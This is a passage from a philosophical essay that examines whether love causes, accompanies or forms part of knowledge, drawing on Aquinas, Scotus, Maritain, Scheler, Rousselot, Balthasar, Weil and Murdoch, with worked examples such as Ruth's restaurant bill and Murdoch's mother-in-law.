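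In some cases the will does determine what a person believes. A passage from *De veritate* 14, published as *Selection from St. Thomas Aquinas*, lists three ways the intellect can come to accept one side of a question. It may see the answer as soon as it understands the terms, it may reach the answer by demonstration, or, if neither settles the matter, the will may choose to assent. The student would be in this last position if she had not read the proof and had decided to take her friend's word for it. Her will would then be part of the reason she held the belief, but Aquinas distinguishes this from having a demonstration.

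The student has now lost ten pounds and may be annoyed. Her will explains why she was thinking about primes that evening and why she stayed with the proof to the end, but not why the proof convinced her. Her will was active the whole time, because she had to keep paying attention. But a person reading in bed at night also has to keep the lamp on, and the light is not part of the story. The example supports the starting claim and suggests that even a desire that lasts as long as the thinking can cause knowledge without being part of it.

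### Where the series stops

Aquinas considers an objection to this account, much like the regress that threatened Augustine's account of searching. If the will moves the intellect to understand something, an act of understanding must come before that act of will. If the will also had to cause that earlier understanding, the series would never end.

Aquinas answers that an act of will always needs an apprehension before it, but not the other way round, so the series stops at the intellect. He adds that God, an intellect higher than ours, starts human thinking. A reader who leaves God out can still accept that some thoughts come to us without our willing them, as Augustine had also noticed.

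Read literally, this reply is about what comes before an act of knowing, whereas the constitutive claim is about what the act contains. But Aquinas's rule also creates a problem for that claim. If every apprehension contained an act of love, which in the relevant sense is an act of will, that act would need an earlier apprehension. The earlier apprehension would contain its own act of love, which would need another apprehension before it, and the endless series would return. It could stop only at an apprehension that contains no act of love, and the constitutive claim does not allow any. Aquinas does not draw this conclusion himself, but it follows from his rule.

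Someone could reply that "before" need not mean earlier in time. Aquinas also recognises a priority of nature, in which one thing depends on another even if both are present at once, as a shadow depends on the body that casts it. Perhaps knowing and loving happen in the same instant, with the loving dependent on the knowing. That would avoid the endless series, but loving would then be no more a part of knowing than a shadow is part of a body. The defender would be claiming only that love always accompanies knowledge, which is weaker than the constitutive claim, and would still need the bridging premise to show that it always does.

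Aquinas answers the same objection differently in *Question Twenty-Two* of *De veritate*, where the series stops at "the natural appetite by which the intellect is inclined to its act." In the *Summa*, he says it stops at the intellect. The *De veritate* answer starts the series with an appetite, but it is the same kind of natural appetite that sight has, not an act of will. To put love at the root of knowing, the constitutive claim would have to rely on this answer and count a power's built-in tendency as love.

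### Why every intellect comes with a will

Aquinas does make knowing and loving inseparable in one respect. In *Summa Theologiae* (part 1, question 19), he argues that any being with an intellect must also have a will, just as any being with sensation has animal appetite. The argument builds on his view that an inclination follows every form. A being with an intellect seeks the good it understands when it lacks that good and rests in it when it has it, and both seeking and resting belong to the will. In CCEL's *Whether the intellect understands the act of the will*, he defines an act of will as "nothing but an inclination consequent on the form understood".

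This principle is about the powers a being has, not about each of its acts. Every animal that can see also has appetites, but a dog on a walk sees many things it does not want. Similarly, anyone who can know can also love, but she need not love everything she knows. People who deny that machines have intellects can use the principle as a premise, since it implies that anything that could not have a will could not have an intellect of this kind either. But the principle does not support the claim that love is part of every act of knowing, because a will that follows on understanding is not part of understanding.

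Aquinas distinguishes knowing from willing even in God, whose intellect and will are both identical with his existence. He says that God necessarily knows everything he knows, but does not necessarily will everything he wills. God could have willed not to create a world, because his goodness would have been complete without one. Aquinas explains this difference by his usual contrast, that knowing ends in the knower while willing ends in the thing willed.

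### Does love have to follow?

The bridging premise also requires that whoever grasps a thing as good loves it. Aquinas accepts this only in a few cases. In the New Advent text he says that everyone necessarily wants happiness, and that those who see God's essence in heaven necessarily love him. People don't necessarily want most other goods, because they can be happy without them. In *Question Twenty-Two* he writes of those who see God that "to the extent that each one knows Him each loves Him." Augustine found knowledge and love inseparable in the mind's knowledge of itself, whereas Aquinas finds them inseparable in seeing God's essence, which no one ordinarily does in this life, and even then the love follows from the seeing.

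Interpreters have long argued over how much freedom this leaves the will. Historians call a philosopher an intellectualist if he gives primacy to the intellect, and a voluntarist if he gives it to the will (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason*). Bowlin (1998), in *Psychology and Theodicy in Aquinas*, reports that for much of the twentieth century the leading scholars thought the mature Aquinas was a voluntarist, who held that the will could in some way move itself apart from the intellect. Later scholars, including Alan Donagan, read him as an intellectualist, for whom the will is a passive power that can choose only what the intellect has judged first to be good and then to be best.

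Bowlin illustrates the intellectualist reading with a man who intends to cross the sea. If he judges three ships equally seaworthy, he can pick any of them. But if he judges one to be the best for the voyage, it seems he has to choose it, given what he intends. Aquinas's Franciscan critics thought such a will would not be free. In 1277, three years after Aquinas died, the bishop of Paris condemned a list of propositions that included the view that the will "cannot abstain from what reason prescribes".

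Hoffmann and Michon (2017), in *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism*, deny that Aquinas is open to this charge. In their view, practical reasoning for Aquinas never leads to a necessary conclusion, because the person can always change a premise or add one. The man who has settled on the best ship may remember that its captain never stops talking, and reconsider. But a student following Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime can't avoid its conclusion by adding premises about the ten pounds. If Hoffmann and Michon are right, knowing that something is good leaves a person much freer than knowing that something is true.

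Bowlin himself thinks Aquinas never worked out a single theory. He suggests that Aquinas used Aristotle's intellectualism to describe ordinary human action and Augustine's voluntarism to explain how Adam could fall.

John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308), a Franciscan, gives the will more independence than Aquinas does on most readings. As Bowlin presents him, Scotus holds that the will is the free and immediate cause of its own acts. The intellect must understand an object once it becomes intelligible, and it cannot choose between assent and dissent, but the will can want one thing, another, or nothing. Scotus says that even a person who apprehends a perfect good in this life may love it but is not forced to by apprehending it.

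For Scotus, then, someone can recognise the best thing there is and not love it, so he would reject the bridging premise. He also thinks the true and the good are less closely united than Aquinas does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas holds that the transcendentals differ only in concept, while Scotus accepts a "formal distinction" between them, which is more than a difference in how we think of them but does not make them separate things.

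Scotus still thinks the will depends on the intellect. One of the Gifford Lectures argues that his reputation as an extreme voluntarist is undeserved, because he thinks the will nearly always acts as the intellect directs. Bowlin likewise notes that, for Scotus, the will cannot act until the intellect has presented an object to it. So Scotus agrees with Aquinas that knowledge comes before love, but they differ over how far a person's knowledge settles what she will love. Giving the will more power, as Scotus does, makes it harder to defend the idea that knowing is loving, because the freer love is, the less any act of knowing can guarantee it.

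### When loving is better than knowing

Aquinas also asks whether the intellect or the will is higher. In the New Advent text (article 3), he answers that the intellect is higher in itself, because its object is simpler and more abstract. The twentieth-century Thomist Cornelio Fabro called this a "rather strange" criterion. Andres Ayala, writing in The Incarnate Word (2023), defends it by arguing that an idea contains a thing's form without the matter that limits it. Aquinas's argument in *Question Twenty-Two* is easier to follow. He argues that someone who knows an excellent thing has its excellence within himself, in a way, while someone who wants it is only related to an excellence outside him, and that having an excellence is better than being related to one.

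But this ranking depends on the object, because whatever we know exists in our minds in the mind's own way. A stone's form exists in a higher way in the mind than in the stone, since in the mind it is free of matter. No human idea is equal to God, but the will can reach out to him as he is. So Aquinas concludes that it is better to know a stone than to love it, and better to love God than to know him. Ayala adds that the will also has a kind of primacy in living, because a person chooses what to live for by willing.

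Aquinas comes close to the completion claim when he discusses God. He writes that "with reference to God knowledge is completed by love", much as colours complete a picture and make it more like the original. His reason for this does not apply to stones, prime numbers or station clocks. He also does not say in these articles how the comparison would go for another human being, who is neither above the soul nor beneath it, although defenders of the domain claim use persons among their main examples.

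Even in the case of God, love can be better than knowledge without giving us more knowledge. An objection in *Question Twenty-Two* quotes Hugh of St. Victor, a twelfth-century theologian, as saying that "love enters in where knowledge remains outside". Aquinas accepts this about God, but if knowledge remains outside, the person who loves God comes closer to him without necessarily learning anything new about him. The domain claim requires the lover to learn something through love. Aquinas allows for that in his account of connatural knowledge, in which a person judges rightly about a thing because of an inclination towards it.

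## Knowledge gained through affection

In New Advent's *Question 45. The gift of wisdom*, another part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas explains judgment by inclination using the example of chastity, the virtue that keeps sexual desire in order. A man who has studied ethics can work out by reasoning whether an act is compatible with chastity, while a chaste man can reach the right answer without such study because he has a "connaturality" with the matter, meaning roughly that chastity has become second nature to him.

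Aquinas had already drawn this distinction at the start of the *Summa*, in the article *Whether this doctrine is the same as wisdom* (CCEL), where he says that a man learned in moral science might judge rightly about virtuous acts "though he had not the virtue". In both places, he uses virtue as a comparison to explain how people know God. A theologian judges divine things after long study, while someone with the gift of wisdom, which Aquinas thinks the Holy Spirit gives, judges them through charity, the love that unites a person to God.

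Aquinas says little about how this kind of judgment works. Haldane (2024), in *Aquinas and Anscombe on Connaturality and Moral Knowledge*, calls Aquinas's remarks "rather sketchy" and collects six terms that Aquinas uses for much the same idea. But these scattered remarks suggest a sequence. It begins with a settled love, which Duke (2018), in *A Loving Kind of Knowing*, describes as an impression that the loved thing leaves on a person's appetite. When the person meets a particular case, it strikes her as fitting or jarring. Aquinas compares this to the sense of taste, which judges flavours according to its own condition. Finally, her intellect judges the case without an argument.

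Suppose four friends are settling a restaurant bill. One of them has just lost her job and ordered only soup. Somebody suggests splitting it equally, and Ruth, who is generous, winces. She says "No, let's not", but she can't explain why until she is on her way home. A student of ethics might have reached the same verdict by considering what each person ate and could afford, but Ruth relied on her reaction to the suggestion.

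In a passage that Haldane quotes, the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe similarly says that someone with no meanness in her will reject an ungenerous act without difficulty, or may never think of it. Anscombe also says that the inclination against the act is itself "a sort of perception" of its meanness, even if the person never puts the judgment into words, so on this view Ruth's wince is already a way of knowing.

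Aquinas makes love a cause of knowledge and not a part of it, even in the gift of wisdom, where he gives love its largest role in knowing. The gift, he writes in the New Advent text, "has its cause in the will", since charity produces it, but "has its essence in the intellect", which does the judging. One objection is that Augustine called wisdom the charity of God, and Aquinas replies that Augustine was speaking of its cause. Another relies on a Latin pun, in which *sapientia* (wisdom) is a "sweet-tasting science" and so belongs to the appetite, which does the tasting. Aquinas replies that the pun doesn't work in Greek.

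### Older sayings about love as knowledge

Some earlier Christian writers had made stronger claims. Gregory the Great, who became pope in 590, wrote *amor ipse notitia est* ("love itself is knowledge"). In the twelfth century, the monk William of Saint-Thierry wrote *amor ipse intellectus est* ("love itself is understanding"). Taken literally, these statements go beyond even the constitutive claim, because they imply that love is the whole of knowledge rather than a part of it.

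Modern Catholic versions soften both. *Lumen Fidei*, a papal letter on faith, renders Gregory's saying as the claim that love is "a kind of knowledge possessed of its own logic". Benedict XVI (2009) spoke about William at a public audience, and the English text gives William's saying as "love in itself is already the beginning of knowledge", which is closer to the starting claim. Vatican Radio's *Pope Benedict XVI in English* (2009), from the same day, has "love itself brings knowledge", which makes love a cause of knowledge. A reader who saw only one of these versions could get quite a different idea of what William believed.

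William's other remarks suggest that he did not equate love with all understanding. In a Latin passage quoted by Rossini, he calls love the soul's sense. He thinks that a bodily sense must in some way change into what it perceives, and that through love the soul changes into what it loves. This is much like the first step in Aquinas's account. William also interprets the two eyes in the Song of Songs verse "Your eyes are doves" as love and faith-filled reason. According to the Vatican letter, he thought they become one when a person rises to the contemplation of God. If reason is an eye too, it presumably understands some things without love.

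A third saying, *ubi amor, ibi oculus* ("where there is love, there is an eye"), is usually attributed to Richard of St Victor, another twelfth-century theologian. It seems to be about attention, so it fits the starting claim well, although Augustine had noticed that fear can direct attention too.

Benedict XVI went further than his translation of William. He asked whether "we only truly know who and what we love", which could express either the domain claim or the completion claim, depending on what "truly" means. He added that without a certain fondness one knows "no one and nothing". This is hard to reconcile with the example of the man who learned about his father's second family from a letter.

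Some theologians think that knowing and loving were once united but later separated. First Things' *Sapientia and Scientia* presents Ellen Charry's argument that the separation began in the twelfth century with Peter Lombard, and that in the modern period knowing the truth "no longer implied loving it". But Aquinas, a medieval writer who valued loving knowledge, also accepted loveless knowledge as real in his example of the learned man without virtue.

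### Where Maritain finds it

The French philosopher Jacques Maritain did the most to turn Aquinas's remarks into a general theory. His paper "On Knowledge Through Connaturality", which he read to a conference on metaphysics in 1951, is a chapter of the Jacques Maritain Center's *The Range of Reason*. He describes a knowledge that arises in the intellect without conceptual connections or demonstration. A moral philosopher who is asked about courage consults his concepts, whereas a brave man consults "the inner bents or propensities" of his own being. Maritain thinks the brave man may know nothing of moral philosophy and be unable to explain what he knows, yet still know virtue as well as the philosopher, and probably better.

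Maritain finds such knowledge in morality, poetry and mystical experience. In morality, he says, a person making a free decision considers the facts and principles he can state, along with hopes, fears and loves that he knows only through his own inclinations. A poet grasps something about the world and himself together, through emotion, and this knowledge pushes him to put it into words. Mystical knowledge tends towards silence. In its Christian form, it depends on charity, and the mystic knows God through love as beyond what human concepts can capture.

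Love plays a different part in each of these. The poet's emotion could be grief or dread rather than love. Maritain also describes a natural mysticism, which he finds in the ancient philosopher Plotinus and in Indian schools of contemplation. Its connaturality is "merely intellectual". The will forces the mind inwards and empties it of every image, so that it can experience the bare existence of the self. This enormous effort is not love of the thing known, except in the very wide sense in which Aquinas counts any act of will as involving love.

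Maritain, the best-known modern champion of connatural knowledge, also sets a firm limit on it. He holds that metaphysics proceeds purely by concepts and reasoning, and that neither its basic insight into being nor sense perception contains "the smallest element of knowledge through inclination". He warns that trying to use poetic, mystical or moral feeling as a tool of philosophy will spoil both the feeling and the philosophy. A glance at a station clock is sense perception, so his view contradicts the constitutive claim in that case.

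Not all connatural knowledge comes from affection, so the word "connatural" can mislead here. *Aquinas on Connaturality and Education* (2012) gives the example of dogs, which know a world of scents far beyond ours because their nature suits them to it. A dog can tell from a scent who has been somewhere without loving the scent.

### How love can produce knowledge

If love depends on knowledge, as Aquinas holds, it seems circular to say that people come to know things by loving them. Duke raises this problem about Aquinas's commentary on Paul's letter to the Romans. There Aquinas says that the Holy Spirit assures believers that they are God's children by producing in them a child's love for its father, so love seems to come before knowledge.

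Duke answers that knowledge comes in two stages. Faith first tells the believer about God, which gives charity something to love. The experience of loving God then helps the believer better understand what she already believed. For example, a believer who has said "Our Father" by rote for years now means it. The account is not circular, because the knowledge that love produces is different from the knowledge it needed to begin. Augustine's learners also started with slight knowledge, but their love motivated them to seek the rest, whereas for Duke the love itself helps the believer understand.

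This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't yet show that people learn anything by loving. Duke says that the more we love a friend, the more we want to know her. That supports only the starting claim, since a person who wants to know her friend better will ask more questions and may learn everything from the answers. Duke also compares the lover of God to an artist who has spent years studying the human body and a sociologist who lives among the people he studies. Both learn from long acquaintance, which is possible without love. Ruth's case is more useful to Duke, because Ruth based her judgment on a reaction that her own generosity produced.

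Duke says that charity gives no knowledge of divine realities beyond those that faith already presents, though it lets the believer understand them differently. This is close to the completion claim. It supports the domain claim only if the difference includes something that an unloving believer would miss. Aquinas does say that the gift of wisdom enables people to judge rightly about divine things and to direct their actions by them, so he seems to think that they can avoid mistakes that others make.

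### Telling an inclination from a prejudice

A landlord meets an applicant for a flat, hears his accent, and feels at once that the man is not the right sort of tenant. The landlord loves his street and the kind of people who have always lived on it. This settled love has shaped him, so the applicant strikes him as jarring, and a judgment follows without argument, just as it did with Ruth. To the landlord, it may feel just as much like seeing what is there.

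Aquinas's account does not help the landlord find out that he is wrong. Aquinas says that a person with the virtue judges rightly, but someone unsure whether his reaction comes from virtue or snobbery needs to know which he has. Aquinas knew that people can go wrong in this way. Doolan's *Maritain, St. Thomas Aquinas, and the First Principles of the Natural Law* quotes him as saying that passion, bad habits or a bad natural disposition can pervert reason. Aquinas's example is Julius Caesar's report that the ancient Germans saw nothing wrong with theft.

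Maritain's first remedy is history, which he thinks has gradually separated the essential inclinations of human nature from the warped ones. His second is for moral philosophers to examine what people know by inclination and clear away the distortions, which is sensible. But he also says that people's inability to justify their most basic moral beliefs is a sign of the beliefs' "greater validity". This is not a reliable sign, because the landlord can't justify his belief either.

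Doolan thinks that Maritain misreads Aquinas on natural law, the basic moral rules that people can know by nature. In his view, Aquinas uses "inclination" to mean a person's natural capacity to form concepts and draw conclusions. People see that they should do evil to no one by understanding the terms, much as they see that a whole is greater than its part, and they work out more specific rules by reasoning. A man who learned from custom that widows should burn on their husbands' funeral pyres could come to see that this was murder. Nevitt (2023), in *Connatural Knowledge of the Natural Law*, argues that Aquinas's position is probably between Maritain's and Doolan's, and that people can know the natural law through either inclination or reason.

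If Nevitt is right, people can use each way of knowing to check the other. Ruth can ask herself on the way home what bothered her, and name the soup and the lost job. If she learned that her friend had asked to pay an equal share because the friend hated being pitied, her discomfort might go away. The landlord can do the same, and if his unease remains after he has read three excellent references, he has a reason to distrust the unease. This check is far from perfect, because people are good at inventing reasons and reasoning can go wrong in the same places as feeling. On Doolan's reading, the Germans knew that stealing was wrong but did not think that robbing outsiders counted as stealing.

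### Trained intuition

A chess master glances at a position and sees that a natural-looking move is a mistake, though it may take her ten minutes to prove it. Years of practice have shaped her, the move looks wrong, and she judges it without argument, so the sequence is the same as Ruth's. She may have loved chess as a child, and she might never have practised enough otherwise. But the move still looks wrong to her even if she is now sick of the game and plays only for the money. Her intuition is reliable because she has lost many games and learned from them. The landlord's judgment isn't corrected in this way, because he never finds out what the people he turned away would have been like as tenants.

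*Virtue, Connaturality and Know-How* argues that practising a virtue makes a person more perceptive, and that the resulting moral knowledge may be a form of know-how. If so, someone might keep the knowledge after they stop loving the virtue. For example, a priest who has heard confessions for forty years may still sense at once what a penitent has left out, even if he stopped caring about chastity long ago.

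A defender can reply that the priest is judging other people. Aquinas thinks that judging well what to do here and now requires moral virtue, because a person's desires affect how his own situation looks to him. A man can teach an ethics class that people should return what they borrow and still believe that he may keep a borrowed drill because its owner seems to have forgotten it. Loving honesty would help him see that he should return it. This is a real advantage, which training in ethics does not seem to guarantee. But love may help here mainly by keeping greed from affecting his judgment, rather than by revealing something that a disinterested neighbour could not see.

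Connatural knowledge gives the domain claim some support, but less in morality than its defenders often suggest, since Aquinas says a learned man can judge rightly without having the virtue. The support is stronger for knowledge of God, if one accepts Aquinas's theology. He says that nobody can have the gift of wisdom without charity, although a person in mortal sin can still learn about God by study. Fogassy (2024), in *Is Second-Person Relatedness a Factor in the Faculty of Understanding*, discusses the biblical prophet Balaam, who received true insights from God but was no saint. Fogassy holds that Balaam understood some things but missed others, including God's power to judge him, because he lacked the right relationship with God.

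None of this supports the constitutive claim, because the learned man, the theologian in mortal sin and Balaam all know something without the love in question. Nor does it defend the domain claim's most appealing example, knowledge of other people. Maritain says that connatural knowledge plays an immense part in how one person knows another, but he develops his theory for virtue, poetry and God. Aquinas's example of the chaste man cannot settle whether a father who loves his son sees more than an equally experienced observer who doesn't love him, which is partly a question about evidence.

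## The view that all knowledge begins in love

Aquinas and Maritain thought that people know many things without any affection for them, but a few twentieth-century writers, most of them Catholic, held that all knowing begins in love. The German philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928), who worked for a time as a Catholic thinker, went furthest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* (2011), he held that only a loving being can know anything.

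### What can appear to a mind

Scheler's starting point is that people notice little of the world. In *Ordo Amoris* ("the order of love"; Scheler, 2012, in a Portuguese translation), he compares each person's settled pattern of loves and hates to a house that the person carries around and cannot leave. The person sees the world only through the windows of this house, whose size, position and colour limit what is visible. Someone who moves to another town sees different things through the same windows.

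Scheler says that we sense a thing's value before we perceive what it is, whereas most people would say that we perceive it first and then find it attractive or not. He compares the value to a trumpet call that announces the thing. He thinks this order is clearest when we resist the pull of something, because then we never perceive where the pull came from. For example, someone absorbed in a novel might feel a faint pull from the kitchen, ignore it, and never find out that the toast was burning.

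Scheler also argues that to know a thing is to share in what it is without becoming part of it. A person can do this only by leaving his own states of mind behind and going out to the thing, a movement Scheler calls love. He concludes that a human being loves before he thinks or wills.

Rodríguez Duplá (2015) examines three of Scheler's attempts to prove that love comes before knowledge. In his main book on ethics, Scheler points out that a room can strike us as cosy before we can say what makes it so. Rodríguez Duplá agrees, but replies that nobody can find a room cosy without at least glimpsing it. The visitor must even have noticed the features that make it cosy, such as the light, although he cannot yet name them. About ten years later, Scheler himself granted that no one loves a thing without knowing something about it, and claimed only that the capacity to love underlies the capacity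 to know.

Scheler proposed two tests of whether love or knowledge is more basic. The first is which drives the other. Lovers want to know more about what they love, and people who lose interest in a subject stop learning about it, so love seems more basic. But as Rodríguez Duplá points out, a student who has to study a dull subject may become enthusiastic about it, and then the knowledge has produced the love. The second test is which can survive without the other. People sometimes remember that a thing was wonderful after forgetting what it was like. Yet someone who has spent hours in a museum may stand before a painting he used to love, see all its colours, and feel nothing. These two cases give opposite answers, so the second test can't settle the matter.

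Rodríguez Duplá finds Scheler's third attempt the most promising. In it, Scheler rejects the theory that perception begins with neutral sensations and that we add value at the end. He holds that every living thing has a surrounding world made up of whatever affects its life, and that it can perceive only what belongs to that world. An experienced sailor, for example, knows that a storm is coming before he can say how, and only then searches the sky for the sign. Even the simplest sensations reach an organism because they point to something that could help or harm it.

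This argument extends the starting claim to things that people perceive without looking for them. We hear a crash outside the window partly because loud noises matter to us. But Scheler traces this selection to the drives of a living body, which a frog has too, and a frog loves flies only in a very wide sense of "love". The argument also concerns what the sailor notices, whereas whether he knows that a storm is coming depends on whether that kind of sky does precede storms.

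Scheler also describes a much more demanding love. In *Does philosophical knowledge presuppose a moral attitude?*, Vendrell Ferran (2022) discusses Scheler's view that philosophers must rise with their whole person towards the essences of things. This act rests on love, and Scheler says that neither everyday life nor the sciences contain it. If this is love in the full sense, a chemist at work and a woman checking a station clock both know things without it.

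### Seeing something as evidence

The French Jesuit Pierre Rousselot (1878–1915) gave love a more specific role. His 1910 article, available in English as *The Eyes of Faith* (Rousselot, 1990), concerns how people come to believe in Christianity. Catholic textbooks of the time taught that a person could first establish by reason, from miracles and prophecies, that God had revealed something, and then choose to believe it. But two people can study the same evidence and only one may find it convincing.

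Rousselot gives the example of two detectives in the same room. Both see every detail, but only one recognizes a certain detail as a clue, and recognizing it as a clue already means seeing what it points to. He thinks love can make this difference in religion. It gives the mind an affinity with God, much like Aquinas's connatural knowledge, so that the believer begins to see facts she has long known as evidence. Catholic Books Review describes the underlying general theory, in which love and desire shape both what we ask about and what we are able to discern.

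Rousselot holds that her love and her insight arrive together. Love lets her see the evidence, and the evidence shows her that the love was reasonable. This is his answer to the objection that she seems to believe because she wants to.

Rousselot's English publisher says that the leading Thomists of his day took the article as "a major assault on their own method". One of his most serious critics was his former professor, Stéphane Harent. On the textbook view, the evidence has to be good enough for someone who does not yet love God, or else an unbeliever has no reason to begin believing. In Aquinas's terms, the will can set the intellect to work, but the object should determine what the intellect sees. Rousselot seems to let the will affect what the intellect sees as well.

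Rousselot can reply that love improves our ability to see what is there without adding anything to it. A violinist may hear that a string is flat when her neighbour does not, but her training did not make it flat. However, the neighbour can check the string with an electronic tuner, while an unbeliever has no similar way to check a believer's insight. In 1920 the head of the Jesuits forbade members of the order to teach Rousselot's theory. Christiansen (2013), writing about Rousselot, quotes a much more sympathetic line from *Lumen Fidei*, that God's love "enables us to see reality with new eyes".

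If Rousselot is right, he has a good case that knowing God requires love. His case that all knowledge requires love is weaker, because the detective in his example can recognise a clue without loving the burglar or the law.

### Receiving what a thing shows

New Polity's essay names the Swiss theologian Hans Urs von Balthasar (1905–1988) in its title but draws on him only for his views on technology. He gives an argument for the essay's main claim in the first volume of his *Theo-Logic*, first published in 1947. He treats truth as something that happens between a knower and a thing that shows itself. A tree shows itself through its shape and colours. A person can also decide what to show, hide things or lie. So a knower has to receive the truth and cannot simply take it. To receive it, she must be ready for the thing to differ from what she expected or wanted. Balthasar regards this readiness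 as an elementary form of love, because it lets the other be what it is.

The argument is strongest when the thing known is a person. A patient may tell one nurse how much he drinks and tell another that he hardly drinks, because he expects the first to listen without contempt. Love can therefore lead to knowledge that observation alone would not have produced. But the patient is responding to how the nurse seems to him, and con artists learn many secrets by seeming kind. When the object is a stone, which cannot choose what to reveal, Balthasar's readiness is hard to distinguish from ordinary open-mindedness.

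In *Love Alone Is Credible* (1963), Balthasar describes a mother who smiles at her baby for weeks until the baby smiles back. He says that the child awakens to love and to knowledge together. A person's knowing may well begin this way, but it doesn't follow that each later act of knowing contains love, because what gives rise to an ability need not be part of every later use of it.

The American philosopher D. C. Schindler, a leading interpreter of Balthasar, defends the view today. In *The Catholicity of Reason* (2013) he rejects the idea, familiar from Hugh of St. Victor, that love enters where knowledge must stay outside. He thinks this idea treats knowing as a way of possessing things and leaves all the generosity to love. For Schindler, reason already reaches beyond itself. He appeals to the experience of surprise, in which someone recognises the answer to her question even though she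 could not have predicted it. A mind that only sorted things into categories it already had could not do this. Schindler makes a good case that knowing is not a kind of possession, but a person can be surprised by a truth, and recognise it, without being glad of it.

### The heart in *Dilexit nos*

In his letter, Francis locates the unity of knowing and loving in the heart. He describes the heart as a coordinating centre, distinct from reason, will and the passions taken separately, where a person puts together everything he experiences. His model is Mary in Luke's Gospel, who "pondered" events she did not yet understand, and he notes that the Greek verb suggests putting two things together.

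According to section 24, the passage on the *Spiritual Exercises* that New Polity's essay quotes, a heartfelt desire for a better-ordered life gives a person the strength to change. During the meditations, something unexpected starts to speak in the heart and calls the person's superficial knowledge into question. Suppose a man is sure that he is content in his job, but during a week of silence he discovers that he dreads going back. He learns that he is unhappy by feeling that dread.

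So Francis has good grounds for denying that feeling is merely an effect of knowledge. But feeling can sometimes correct knowledge without being present in all knowledge, and Francis does not claim in this section that it is always present. He also admits that the meaning of "heart" is "imprecise and hard to situate within our human experience".

An essay in the magazine Comment tries to make the letter's claim more precise. It describes the heart as judgment by the whole person and borrows the distinction between notional and real assent from John Henry Newman, a nineteenth-century theologian. A businessman gives notional assent to honesty if he merely agrees that it is better than dishonesty, and real assent if he also feels this and acts on it. Notional assent is still assent to something true, so the distinction fits the completion claim better than the constitutive one.

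### Passion in science and attention in school

Some thinkers have reached similar views without relying on Christian doctrine. Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, argues in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that science could not function without "intellectual passions". Scientists could record endless facts, so they need a sense of which ones are interesting or beautiful. They also need enough passion to pursue a discovery for years before they can prove it.

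Polanyi illustrates why accuracy is not enough with the work of Theodore Richards, who won a Nobel Prize for measuring atomic weights very precisely. Chemists then found that most elements are mixtures of atoms of different weights. One of them, Frederick Soddy, remarked that the measurements now seemed about as interesting as the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty. The figures were as accurate as ever, but scientists had less reason to care about them. This supports the view that all knowledge begins in love, but it also shows the view's limits, since Richards's figures were still true after people lost interest in them.

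The French philosopher Simone Weil (1909–1943) was deeply religious, but a reader can accept her account of attention without sharing her faith. In an essay on school studies, she notices that pupils who are told to pay attention frown, hold their breath and tense their muscles, but two minutes later cannot say what they were attending to. Real attention, for Weil, is closer to waiting. The pupil keeps what she knows within reach and doesn't rush to an answer. Weil blames most bad translations and wrong solutions in geometry on seizing an idea too soon. She believes that the same ability lets a person ask someone in pain "What are you going through?" and take in the reply. In her view, a pupil who struggles with geometry for an hour and fails has therefore still been practising love of her neighbour.

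### The mother-in-law

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) took the idea of attention from Weil (Literariness, *Analysis of Iris Murdoch's Novels*, 2019) and called it "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Her main example comes from the essay "The Idea of Perfection" in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970).

Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* quotes Murdoch's example of a mother, M, who feels hostile to her daughter-in-law, D. M finds D good-hearted but "certainly unpolished and lacking in dignity", too familiar, sometimes rude, and tiresomely childish. She dislikes D's accent and clothes, and feels that her son has married beneath him. But M is very correct and behaves beautifully to D throughout, so nobody could guess what she thinks. Murdoch supposes that the couple have emigrated, or that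 D has died, so that nothing in the story depends on M's outward conduct.

M is intelligent and able to criticise herself, so instead of settling into her grievance, she reflects that she is old-fashioned, perhaps prejudiced and snobbish, and certainly jealous. She decides to look again, and over time she comes to find D refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, spontaneous rather than undignified, and delightfully youthful rather than tiresomely childish.

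Murdoch is arguing against philosophers who thought that morality consists of choices and public actions. M has done something morally important without any outward sign of it. The example also bears on whether love helps people to know. A sceptic could say that M has learned nothing, because D's behaviour has not changed and M has only swapped unkind words for kind ones.

The two sets of words do imply different things about D, however. If D's familiarity came from a lack of respect, she would probably be more familiar with people she looked down on, whereas if it came from openness, she would treat the bishop and the plumber alike. M may well remember occasions that would help her decide between the two, and she may have given them no weight when she was jealous. So she can learn something about D without new information, much as Rousselot's detective does.

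It is less clear that love taught her this. M had to notice her own jealousy and want to be fair, and a neighbour with no reason to be jealous might have seen D's good qualities years earlier without loving D. Murdoch would probably answer that being fair to a particular person, over time and against one's own wishes, is a kind of love.

### Whether love distorts

Love also misleads people. A mother who adores her son may be the last to notice that he is taking money from her purse. Polanyi knew that a passion for harmony helped Johannes Kepler find the laws of planetary motion, but also convinced him, wrongly, that the five regular solids fit between the planets' orbits. Francis quotes the prophet Jeremiah's warning that the heart is "devious above all else", and calls our hearts "frail and wounded".

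Even in Scheler's theory, a lover cannot tell at the outset whether he is seeing truly. Zhok explains in *On Scheler’s Metaphysics of Love* that love always reaches towards a higher value in a thing than the lover has yet felt. That value may already be there, love may help to bring it about, or it may not be there at all and the love may prove to be a delusion. Since this kind of love looks for what is best in a person, it also seems a poor way to learn about his faults.

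Scheler replies that only disordered love deceives. He believes that things deserve love in an objective order, and that a person becomes infatuated when he treats a limited good as if it could satisfy him completely. Scheler gives a useful sign of infatuation, which is that the person no longer senses that there is anything further to find. A man who is certain after three weeks that he understands his girlfriend perfectly is probably infatuated. But the sign can fail, because people can also keep discovering imaginary virtues in each other for a long time.

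Murdoch thinks that selfish feelings such as jealousy and vanity distort what we see, and that love is the effort to see past them. But she admits that M may have had several motives, including reluctance to think that her son had made a mistake. If that reluctance moved M, her kinder picture of D could be wishful thinking that grew out of love for her son. If we say that such affection isn't real love because it misleads, we make it true by definition that love helps us see accurately.

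The Comment essay gives a more practical answer. It separates the heart from passing moods, such as those of a husband who has lost the "spark" and takes this as proof that the marriage was wrong. It argues that judging with the heart takes training, like any virtue, and that people should make important decisions with the help of others who can correct their distortions. This is good advice, and following it means checking judgments made from love against something else.

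### How far the word can stretch

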